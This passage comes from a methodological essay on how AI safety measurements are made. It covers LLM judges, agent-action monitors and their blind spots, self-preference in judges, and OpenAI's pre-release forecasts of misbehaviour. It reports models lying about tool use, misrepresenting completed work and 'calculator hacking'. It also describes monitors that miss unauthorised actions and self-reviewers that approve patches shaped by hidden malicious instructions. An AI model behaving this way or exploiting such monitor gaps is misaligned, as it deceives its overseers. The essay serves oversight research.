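Changing the judge can also change a measured rate, even when the model under test stays the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores may shift with the judge model. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in Garak, an open-source program that sends hostile prompts to a language model and reports how often they succeed.

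Garak's own evaluators, mostly simple rules that look for certain words or patterns, labelled about 23,000 responses from three models as successes or failures. The responses covered 25 categories of attack. A language model then labelled the same responses, and its labels differed from the evaluators' on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the categories. They differed on more than half of responses in six of those categories, and on 97% in one.

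The success rate can move by no more than the disagreement rate, and it may move much less because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. In the study's own check, the language model that served as the reference disagreed with a human on 14 of 200 responses, or 7%. It counted 10 extra successes and missed 4, so its success rate was only 3 points too high. The study's uncertainty ranges, which reach 33 points in either direction, are calculated as if all of a judge's errors went in the same direction, so they are better read as worst cases than as confidence intervals.

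Erez and colleagues report that replacing the rules with a language model raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. Accuracy here means agreement with the reference model, not with people, and the paper's first author did the human check. The rules still scored higher in four of the 22 categories, so a newer judge isn't always an improvement.

An organisation that upgrades its judge can keep old responses and have both the old and new judges label them. If the failure rate on those responses rises from 4% to 6%, the change must come from the judge. Without this overlap, a reader who sees the rate rise between two reports can't tell whether the model got worse.

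### Estimating a grader's bias by regression

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute propose estimating the judge's bias and the difference between models together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. In simplified form:

score = average + grader effect + model effect + (grader × model) effect

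The grader effect shows whether the LLM judge is generally harsher or more lenient than a person. The model effect shows which model's answers score higher. The interaction term shows whether the difference between the judge's scores and a person's depends on which model is being graded.

Suppose a person gives model A an average of 6 out of 10 and model B an average of 5, while the judge gives both 5. The judge is half a point harsher on average, but A's lead disappears because of an interaction between judge and model: the judge scores A one point lower than the person does and B the same. If the judge had scored both models half a point lower, A would still lead by one point. General harshness matters when someone applies a fixed threshold, but it takes an interaction like this one to reverse a ranking.

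Dubois and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which returns a range of plausible values for each effect. For scores from 1 to 10, it places answers on a continuous hidden scale and estimates the cut-off points between scores, because the difference in quality between a 3 and a 4 may not equal that between an 8 and a 9. Analysts can include answer length as a variable to see whether a judge gives longer answers higher scores, or compare several judges at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the same approach works for pass-or-fail results and counts of mistakes.

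The method shows where a judge differs from people, which a single agreement statistic can't do. But it needs people to grade some of the same answers, and it doesn't show whether the judge or the people are right when they disagree. The worked examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how large these biases are in practice.

### What calibration could mean for a governance index

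The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic 2.66 out of 4.3. The score is not a probability, so there is no observed frequency to compare it with, and neither a reliability diagram nor a Brier score applies. If the publisher claimed that companies with higher grades would have fewer serious incidents, later events could test that forecast.

Some governance figures look like probabilities but are hard to check. Mengesha and colleagues gave the label Mitigating a weight of 58.6% in their self-harm case. Checking that weight would require many cases with similar weights and, for each one, later and better figures for harm and exposure. If the weights are well calibrated, about 59% of the labels should turn out to be right. Until someone collects such cases, the weight describes the analysts' uncertainty under their own assumptions.

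Indices made of yes-or-no items are easier to correct. Suppose an LLM coder scored companies on the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, with the invented monitor's sensitivity and specificity. A company that really disclosed 95 items would get about 76 points, and one that disclosed 14 would get about 13. The companies would stay in the right order, but the gap between them would shrink from 81 points to 63. The Rogan–Gladen correction could restore the gap if the coder's error rates were the same for both companies, but the rates might differ if one company publishes clear tables and the other scatters its disclosures across blog posts.

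For letter grades, calibration can mean that each grade matches a stated set of facts. A scale might reserve a B for companies where, within the past year, an outside auditor has tested the procedure for halting a release. Anyone with access to the records could then check whether a company with a B meets that condition.

Calibration can also mean that a B from one reviewer is equivalent to a B from another. Regression could estimate how harsh each reviewer is if enough of them graded the same companies in the same domains. Only the publisher of the AI Safety Index has the individual grades needed to do this for the index.

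A grade should also mean the same thing in every edition. To check this, a publisher could write descriptions of a few fictional companies and have reviewers grade them each year alongside the real ones. If the same description received a C in one edition and a D in the next, the reviewers had become stricter, and a similar fall in a real company's grade would be weak evidence that its safety practices had worsened.

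## What reviewing a tool's own outputs can and cannot show

To correct a measured rate, a team needs human labels for transcripts the monitor did not flag as well as for those it did. Teams can easily skip the unflagged transcripts, because their reviewers already spend their time on flagged ones and can check the monitor as they go.

### Reading only what the tool flagged

Reviewers who read all 356 transcripts that the hypothetical monitor flagged will confirm that 160 contain unauthorised actions, a precision of 45%. They will learn nothing about the 40 unauthorised actions it missed, because those are among the 9,644 transcripts that nobody opened. A monitor that missed 400 could produce the same 356 flags and the same precision.

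If a team calculates a monitor's sensitivity from only the transcripts the monitor flagged, it will get 100%, because the monitor flagged every case the team knows about. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises when a test result influences who gets the definitive examination, for example when doctors take biopsies only from patients with a suspicious scan.

Reading some unflagged transcripts removes the bias only if the team also weights them. Suppose the team reads 500, finds two misses and puts them in one table with the 356 flagged transcripts. Sensitivity will appear to be 99% (160 / 162) and specificity 72% (498 / 694), when the true figures are 80% and 98%. As in any enriched sample, the undersampled group needs extra weight, so each of the 500 should count about 19 times.

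### Looking for the misses

If the team picked the 500 transcripts at random, two misses imply about 39 among all 9,644 unflagged transcripts and a sensitivity of 81%. But the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.05% to 1.4%, or about 5 to 139 missed actions. With the 160 confirmed cases held fixed, sensitivity could be from 54% to 97%. If there were 39 misses in total, the team also had about a one in eight chance of finding none in its sample. By the rule of three, finding none would show only that sensitivity was probably above 73%.

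Reading more helps slowly. Eight misses in 2,000 unflagged transcripts would put sensitivity between about 68% and 91%.

Weighted sampling can give a more accurate estimate for the same amount of reading. Of the unflagged transcripts, 1,000 received a score of 0.2 and contain 30 of the misses, while 8,644 received 0.01 and contain the other ten. If the team reads 250 from each group and weights the results, the typical error in its estimate of the number of misses falls from about 27 to 21. The improvement is modest because the team still has a three-in-four chance of finding none of the ten misses in the lower-scoring group, and finding one would add about 35 to the estimate.

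Planting cases takes less work than reading random transcripts. If the team inserts 100 unauthorised actions and the monitor catches 80, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs only from 71% to 87%. This estimate covers only planted actions, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. A team could use both methods, running planted cases every week to check that the monitor still catches known violations and reading random transcripts to find kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant.

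### When the tool helps to set the right answer

A different error, incorporation bias, occurs when the tool's label becomes part of the reference standard. Suppose two blinded coders label every transcript, and the team uses the monitor's label to settle their disagreements. The coders disagree on half of the transcripts that the monitor got wrong and agree on the correct label for the other half. The tie-breaking rule counts 20 misses as correct decisions and 98 false alarms as confirmed violations. Measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 93% and precision from 45% to 72%. Blinding the coders doesn't prevent this, because the bias enters when the team combines their labels.

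Asking a tool to check its own reasons is also circular. A monitor that misreads "don't email the press" as a ban on all outside email will flag a message to a supplier and cite the ban as its reason. If asked whether that reason justifies the flag, the monitor will probably confirm that it does, but this adds no evidence that the flag was correct. Stated reasons are still useful to human reviewers, who can catch the mistake by comparing the reason with the user's instructions.

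Some teams run one model several times and count the runs as separate coders. If the model misses the same 40 of the 200 actions it should flag every time, the runs will agree perfectly on those 200 actions, but sensitivity will still be 80%. A similar problem arises when one grader both makes a forecast and decides whether it came true.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several different models is better than rerunning one, but their mistakes still overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine LLM judges on a panel were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

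The paper converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation would not raise the result above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

About half of the judges' shared errors came from choosing the label "contradiction" too often, which suggests a common bias. However, some of the 51 items may have had the wrong reference label, which would make every judge seem wrong on those items.

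*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Treating their votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85, so margins of error should have been about 1.7 times as wide. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the judges' shared errors. The three models that Caban used to check his coding may also have shared errors.

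Shared errors matter most when a team relies on several tools to catch what one would miss. Three monitors that each catch 160 of the 200 unauthorised actions would together miss one or two if their errors were unrelated. But if 20 of the 200 actions are of a kind that none of the monitors can detect, the three together will miss at least those 20.

Comparing the monitors' flags won't reveal those 20. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice and counting how many animals they catch both times. If a team used this method with two of these monitors, about 142 actions would appear on both lists, and the estimated total would be 160 × 160 / 142, or about 180, which leaves out the 20 that neither monitor can detect.

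### Judges that favour similar models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs too highly. Leaderboards often deal with it by not letting a model judge itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that this isn't enough, because judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes.

Researchers gave 39 models the same 8,707 questions in two forms, multiple-choice and written-answer. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how much its mistakes overlapped with a judge's, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. Nine judges then marked the models' written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% from Llama-3.1-70B,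 even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score were still between 0.35 and 0.65. A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

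Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They warn that this could make panels of judges less useful. Their evidence is correlational and limited to multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ today.

### Monitors that judge their own actions

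Companies sometimes have an agent review its own work, such as code it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. The action stayed the same, so differences in writing style couldn't explain a change in the rating.

In one experiment, a model wrote patches (code changes) and rated how likely they were to be correct. Its ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUC of 0.99 when it gave them in a new conversation. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the rating was a follow-up question in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings rose most for broken patches. In another setting, reviewing its own work made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch influenced by malicious instructions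 hidden in the code.

Merely telling a model that it had written something had little effect on the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had just taken the action itself, and weak or absent when another model or a person had supplied the action. Developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples, so a self-reviewing agent could do well in validation and much worse on its own actions.

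A fair test therefore has to let the agent act first and then judge its own actions. Developers can also send each action to a new conversation for review, which avoids this particular bias but doesn't remove mistakes that the agent and the reviewer share because they are the same model.

### Two AI judges and 27 doctors

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test how nine chatbots respond to people with mental-health problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with vulnerabilities such as mania or psychosis, and a judge scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

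Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored all 810 conversations. Their overall risk scores correlated at 0.91, so Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge made little difference. But when 27 doctors rated individual exchanges from the conversations, their ratings correlated with an AI judge's at only 0.49.

The 0.91 and 0.49 figures come from different kinds of measurement, so the gap between them does not show how much the AI judges got wrong. The 0.91 figure is for whole conversations and a score that combines 13 dimensions, which averages out much of the random error. The 0.49 figure is for single exchanges scored on one dimension by a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

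Weilnhammer and colleagues compare the AI judge's correlation of 0.49 with doctors' ratings to the correlation of 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. They conclude that the automated ratings were "at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment". Because the doctors' ratings were noisy, even a judge that perfectly matched their shared view would correlate with any one doctor at only about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41). After the standard correction for this noise, the AI judge's correlation with that shared view was about 0.77.

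This supports their reading, but not strongly. Only 104 exchanges had ratings from two or more doctors, so the true correlation between doctors could be from about 0.24 to 0.56, and the judge may be no better than a doctor. The doctors' shared view could also be mistaken. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. The lead author is a psychiatrist and agreed more closely with the judge on a third of the conversations, but he also helped design the audit.

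Another check was partly circular because a chatbot had written the test responses to match the judge's own scoring definitions. The judge separated high-risk responses from low-risk ones almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 0.98. This shows that the judge can recognise extreme versions of what its rubric describes.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also looked for self-preference. When four of the audited chatbots acted as judges, they scored their own behaviour as 0.9 points less concerning, on average, than the other three judges did. The study's turn-by-turn results include a model judging itself, because Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual turns and was also one of the nine audited chatbots. The researchers say self-preference doesn't affect their results because the main judges were not among the audited chatbots, but that is true only of Opus 4.5, which scored whole conversations.

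Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average risk in the whole-conversation scores, at 1.02. With GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, its average rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that this is still lower than the next-best chatbot's 3.02 in the main audit, but the two scores came from different judges. Confirming the ranking would require having GPT-5 judge the other chatbots too.

### What consistency tests can reveal

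A team can find some of a tool's errors without human labels by checking whether its outputs are consistent. If a monitor flags a transcript and clears an identical copy, one of those verdicts must be wrong. If it flags both, both verdicts may be right or both may be wrong, so passing a consistency test doesn't show that the tool is accurate.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from RAND, a research organisation, that automates such tests. The program makes altered copies of the items a judge will grade, using the same two kinds of edit as *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Some copies differ only in layout, wording or length, while in others a language model has reversed the quality being graded. The program also repeats identical items and can edit an agent's transcript to add or remove a violation.

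None of the four judges tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. On FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety, the judges correctly labeled only half of the reversed responses on average. That is a serious warning if the reversed responses were sound, and a person who reviewed them accepted them all without changes. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, people had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts in which the software had tried to insert a violation. A judge can therefore fail a test because the test item is flawed, so someone has to check the items.

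The sample is too small to rank the judges. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 inserted violations and each of the other three caught 14, but the confidence interval for 11 out of 16 runs from 41% to 89%. The best combination of three judges made as many errors as the best single judge.

The harness in Dev and colleagues' study counts how often a judge gives the expected score. On student essays, the judges did so on average for 37.5% of unaltered copies and for 35% to 52.5% of copies with a new layout. They had trouble grading the essays in any layout, and these results don't support the study's conclusion that layout changes did more damage than paraphrasing. Layout did seem to matter on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but paraphrasing did more damage on FORTRESS. Teams that use the harness should compare each result with the one for unaltered copies.

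### Rebuilding a text from its label

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, proposes a more ambitious check for cases where no trustworthy human labels exist. A language model first labels a text, for example as having negative sentiment. It then writes many new texts from that label and a general description of the original. A separate program measures how similar in meaning the new texts are to the original, since they should be similar if the label is right. The label fails if this similarity is lower than in 95% of comparisons among texts the model wrote from the same label.

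Two other tests must pass first. When the model labels the new texts it has written, it should return the label each text was written from, and texts written from different labels should be clearly different.

These tests can expose a bad set of labels. On a five-point sentiment scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled two passages "mostly negative". When it wrote new passages to fit that label and then classified them, it chose that label only 5% to 7% of the time. A researcher would know from this that the scale was too fine for the model, without asking anyone to label passages.

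A pass is much harder to interpret. Hansen acknowledges that the method would miss a model that reversed positive and negative both when labelling and when writing, but considers this highly unlikely. A misplaced boundary is a more plausible error. If the invented monitor's model wrongly treated every outside email as unauthorised, all three tests could still succeed, because the model would label an innocent outside email as unauthorised, write similar emails as examples of unauthorised actions, and then give those examples the same label.

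This matters for Hansen's comparison with human labels on sentences from financial news. The human labels matched the model's on 65% of the sentences that the human coders had disagreed on and 92% of those they had agreed on. The new method accepted 68% and 82% respectively. Where the human and model labels differed, the human label was always "neutral", and the method often supported the model's label. Hansen suggests that the model detected effects on share prices that people had missed. That may be true of some sentences, but a model that labels news as good or bad too readily would also write its examples that way, so the method would still accept its labels.

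The method can also reject good labels, and it doesn't work if a model will label a kind of text but refuses to write it. Hansen gives hate speech as an example, and transcripts of dangerous behaviour by agents could cause the same problem.

### Three models vote on security incidents

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* used votes by Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models to rank security risks by number of incidents. It was written by members of a working group at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The project has several of the problems described above, and it published enough data for others to examine them.

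Human checks showed that precision varied greatly between categories. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, but only 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models search by meaning, so most labels in that category were wrong despite the voting. The project used its estimates of precision and sensitivity to correct the counts, which is much better than trusting the votes.

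The reference standard has a weakness. One reviewer, also an author of the project, labelled 1,200 incidents, then looked at the models' votes before choosing the final labels. The reviewer's first labels differed from the models' consensus on 75% of the incidents, or about 900, but the final labels differed on only 553. If both figures cover the same 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer at least 347 times. Some of those changes probably corrected mistakes, and others may have come from anchoring on the votes.

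The project then tested whether better classifiers would change the incident ranking. None of the four models it tried beat the existing classifier, and the paper concludes that the ranking doesn't depend on which classifier produced it. But three of the four were the same models that had voted earlier. The test also treated the reviewer's final labels as correct, and the project had already used those 1,200 incidents to calibrate the classifier. The correlation of 0.918 between the classifier's ranking and the reviewer's is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

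The project also tried its method on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled, and reproduced only 26% of that group's labels. The sample is small and covers only AI agents, so 26% is not a good estimate of accuracy on the main collection. The low agreement is still a reason to have a second reviewer label a random sample of the 1,200 without seeing the votes. The project published the first reviewer's blind labels alongside the final ones, so anyone can recalculate the results using the blind labels.

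## Predicting outcomes in advance

In a prospective prediction, a team fixes a forecast before the outcome exists and scores it afterwards by a rule chosen in advance. Nobody can look up the outcome beforehand, so the forecast is harder to influence, even by accident. The OWASP reviewer, by contrast, could look at the models' votes before settling on the final labels.

### The parts of a prospective test

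Suppose the company with the invented monitor plans to switch its agents to a new language model on 1 July. In June the team has the new model redo a sample of old tasks, and the monitor flags 4.5% of the transcripts. To turn this figure into a prospective prediction, the team needs five things:

1. A frozen tool. The team leaves the monitor's instructions, threshold and underlying model alone until the test is over.
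2. A stated outcome, here the share of July's transcripts that the monitor flags. "More problems than before" would be too vague to score.
3. A date. The team files the forecast with an outsider in June and counts July's flags on 1 August.
4. A scoring rule, which fixes how the team will measure the forecast's error.
5. A baseline, which is a simple forecast to beat. The obvious one is that the flagged rate will stay at 3.56%.

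In July the monitor flags 420 of 10,000 transcripts, or 4.2%. The forecast of 4.5% misses by 0.3 percentage points, and the baseline of 3.56% misses by 0.64. One common scoring rule, the negative log-likelihood, depends on how probable each prediction made the observed count. A count of 420 is nearly 100 times as probable at 4.5% as at 3.56%, so the forecast scores much better than the baseline.

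The baseline matters because a small error can still be a bad result. If the monitor had flagged 3.6% of July's transcripts, a forecast of 3.9% would also have missed by 0.3 points. But the baseline would have missed by only 0.04 points, so the team would have done better to use it instead of the simulation.

### Tests that resemble forecasts

Three other kinds of test can look like prospective predictions in a published paper.

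| Test | Outcomes when the team fixes its tool or forecast | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective fit | The team has seen them | The team adjusts the tool until it fits |
| Temporal holdout | They exist, but the team has set them aside | Leakage, or a second attempt after a bad result |
| Outcome-blinded forecast | They exist, but the team hasn't looked | The team has heard something related |
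| Prospective prediction | They don't exist yet | Conditions change before the outcome |

An outcome-blinded forecast is the kind of forecast easiest to confuse with a prospective one. Someone who forecasts July's flagged rate in August may not have opened the July counts. But colleagues may have complained all month that the new agents kept emailing customers, and this could affect how the forecaster sets up the simulation.

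### How OpenAI simulated a deployment

The most detailed public test of this kind comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took recent conversations with an older model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply.

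An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. An LLM judge, GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed prompt for each category, also checked them for 20 known kinds, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The researchers used the share of replies in each category as their forecast. After the release, they ran the same judge on real conversations and compared the rates.

Real conversation openings have an advantage over handwritten tests because models often recognise handwritten tests as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

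The main trial concerned GPT-5.4, with openings from conversations with GPT-5.2. The researchers preregistered three hypotheses, meaning that they filed them publicly with the planned analysis before looking at the results:

1. The simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the assumption that they would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.
2. It would also do better than forecasts from "challenging prompts", a standard OpenAI test made of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour.
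3. No new kind of misbehaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

### The results for GPT-5.4

The simulation did not beat the previous model's rates. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were really no better than the baseline.)

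The simulation narrowly beat the challenging prompts, with a better score in six of nine categories and a p-value of 0.047. The significance test reversed the winner in each of the 512 possible combinations of categories, and 24 of these were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real result. Two more would have raised the p-value above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The challenging prompts were also a weak baseline. The researchers turned the prompt results into forecasts by fitting a line for each category to data from only three earlier models. For advice on non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. GPT-5.2's earlier rate of 13.3 would have been much closer.

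As predicted, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. This result covers only behaviour that occurs in at least one reply in 35,000, and it assumes that the audit would detect anything that appeared ten or more times in about 700,000 replies. The evidence for that assumption is a single past case, in which the audit would have caught a problem called calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

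The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast based on GPT-5.2's earlier rate of 11.0 would have been off by a factor of about three.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to openings from its own real conversations. The simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so much of the error came from the simulated environment rather than from changes in what users asked. They suspect a technical difference between the simulation and the live system, which they have since fixed. Without errors from the environment, the largest miss would have been about 2.5-fold. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after the miss, so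 it still needs testing on a new forecast.

The environment is an even bigger problem for coding agents, whose actions depend on files and online services. The team had a language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original code and logs. When another model was asked to tell a real ending from a simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance. This is good evidence that the simulations look real, but weaker evidence that they would predict what a new agent will do.

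### Why a correlation of 0.91 did not beat the baseline

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 is as large as the step from 10 to 100. This seems hard to reconcile with the forecasts' failure to beat GPT-5.2's old rates.

The correlation is high mainly because the categories differ so much in frequency. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about five. Any forecast that separates common problems from rare ones will correlate well with the outcome, and the old rates do this too. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation, with a typical error of a factor of 1.75, and 0.87 for the old rates, with a typical error of a factor of 1.80.

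Like AUC, this correlation would also have stayed the same if the researchers had halved all their forecasts.

The table shows five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's old rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
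| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. But its poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out the gain. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average score. The scoring rule gives common categories more weight, so they dominate the result.

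Williams and colleagues put more emphasis on whether the simulation predicted the direction of change. Over three releases, it was right for 12 of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, while the challenging prompts were right for 7. But developers can't know beforehand which rates will change that much, and over all 27 comparisons the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16.

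The researchers also note that the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories with changes of that size. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only the categories in which a forecast of "no change" was bound to be wrong. Even if its average error is no smaller, a simulation that usually gets the direction of change right can warn a developer that something is about to get worse, which a forecast of no change can never do.

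### How far to trust the test

The team changed its pipeline after GPT-5.4 came out. It filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines.

| Version | p-value against the old rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
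|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts were prospective, and they supported neither of the first two hypotheses. The April forecasts were outcome-blinded. Williams and colleagues say that the final win over the challenging prompts should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

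The March date seems slightly inconsistent with the rest of the paper's timeline. The paper says that the team filed the forecasts before the release, but it also says that measurement began on 12 March, seven days after the release, which puts the release on 5 March. Time zones may explain the difference, and the forecasts came before the measured conversations either way.

OpenAI staff also built the simulation and ran the test, so the test was not independent. They reported results that weakened their case, including that an error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts had favoured the simulation. But outsiders can't repeat the work because they don't have the conversations.

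Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation. The team repeated it with openings from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. This is much less accurate than what OpenAI can achieve with its own data, but it would let an outside group publish forecasts for several companies' models.

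A harder problem is that the same judge labelled the simulated and real replies, which makes the two rates comparable but hides any error that affects both. Suppose the new agents in the invented company commit 400 unauthorised actions in 10,000 transcripts, and the monitor can't detect 200 of them. With its usual error rates on everything else, it would flag about 3.5% of transcripts both in the simulation and in July. The forecast would appear accurate even though the number of unauthorised actions had doubled.

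People can check for this by labelling some of the real outcomes without seeing the judge's answers. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Simulations*, a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and the researchers compared the clinicians' labels with an LLM judge's. The lead author works for Ash's developer, so this study wasn't independent either, but its reference labels didn't come from the judge being tested.

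OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) announced that the company had begun using the method before releases. If OpenAI publishes each set of forecasts before the model is released and doesn't change them afterward, a few more releases will show whether the simulation predicts better than the old rates do.

### A stress test of university policies

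Governance researchers sometimes use "prospective" for work that looks at the future without predicting it. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) looked for the "breakpoint" at which the public rules of five Western Australian universities stop giving a usable answer as AI becomes more independent.

The study used 15 scenarios in five groups. In each group, the AI went from assisting a person, to carrying out a delegated task, to acting on its own. In one group, for example, it first gave private help with lectures, then attended class for a student, and then represented the student in an appeal. Poudyal checked each scenario against each university's documents, 133 in all, and scored six features, such as whether the rules name someone with the authority to decide, from 0 to 3. Fixed rules turned the scores into a result.

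The documents gave a complete route to a decision in 16 of 25 cases where AI assisted, 4 of 25 where it had a delegated task, and none of the 25 where it acted alone. Poudyal froze the scenarios, codebook and documents on 20 July 2026 and began coding the next day, so he could not adjust the rules to suit the results.

But freezing the codebook doesn't make the scores reliable. Poudyal wrote the scenarios, coded every case and audited the coding himself, without a second coder. In 30 of the 55 cases without a complete route, the only outright failure was a score of 1 for authority, where a 2 would have passed. Another coder might have given some of those cases a 2. Poudyal acknowledges that other researchers still need to replicate the coding.

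The study also has no outcomes to score predictions against. Poudyal says his scenarios are not forecasts, and he leaves open whether the documents can be used to predict how universities will respond to real cases. Someone could test this by sending each university a written enquiry based on each scenario. The forecast would be that a named official gives a decision within 30 days more often in the 20 cases with a complete route than in the other 55. The baseline would be no difference between the groups. If the baseline held, the gaps in the documents would matter less than they seem to, perhaps because staff settle such questions informally.

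### Turning incident labels into forecasts

The incident-monitoring scheme of Mengesha and colleagues also does not predict outcomes. Its labels, such as Escalating or Receding, compare two past periods. For example, a Mitigating label for 2025 means that exposure grew and harm per unit of exposure fell between 2024 and 2025. Of their five worked cases, two are Mitigating and three are Unclassifiable, so the scheme has not yet produced an Escalating or Receding label to test.

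Self-driving cars are the best test case because American companies must report certain crashes to the government. Recorded crashes with injury or damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4. A forecast for 2026 could be that the cars will drive further and the crash rate will fall again by at least 5%.

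The team would have to freeze the way it estimates distance as well as the source of the crash figures. The 2025 distance is partly guesswork, since Mengesha and colleagues scaled it up from milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had announced. If a better source next year gave a distance a third lower than the old method would, the crash rate would appear 50% higher even if nothing had changed on the roads.

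"The same label as last year" is normally a good baseline, but here it would be identical to the forecast. A better baseline is a prediction based only on the number of incidents. Because crashes nearly doubled, that prediction would be that the cars will become more dangerous. The scheme's main claim is that adjusting for exposure gives a truer picture, and next year's crash rate could show which approach was more useful.

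The self-harm case shows how a baseline can be too easy to beat. By the scheme's estimates, chatbots responded badly in about a third of the relevant conversations in 2025. That average combines a rate of 60% until July with one of 8% from October. If the rate stayed at 8% throughout 2026, it would be about a quarter of the 2025 average, and a forecast of further improvement would come true even though nothing had improved since October. The fair baseline is the rate in the last months of 2025.

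Two cases would also prove very little. Even if the scheme predicted the direction correctly for eight harms out of ten, guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about one time in 18.

### Governance indices and later events

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no AI governance index that researchers had tested against later incidents or enforcement. The search didn't cover journals or news reports, so such a test may exist.

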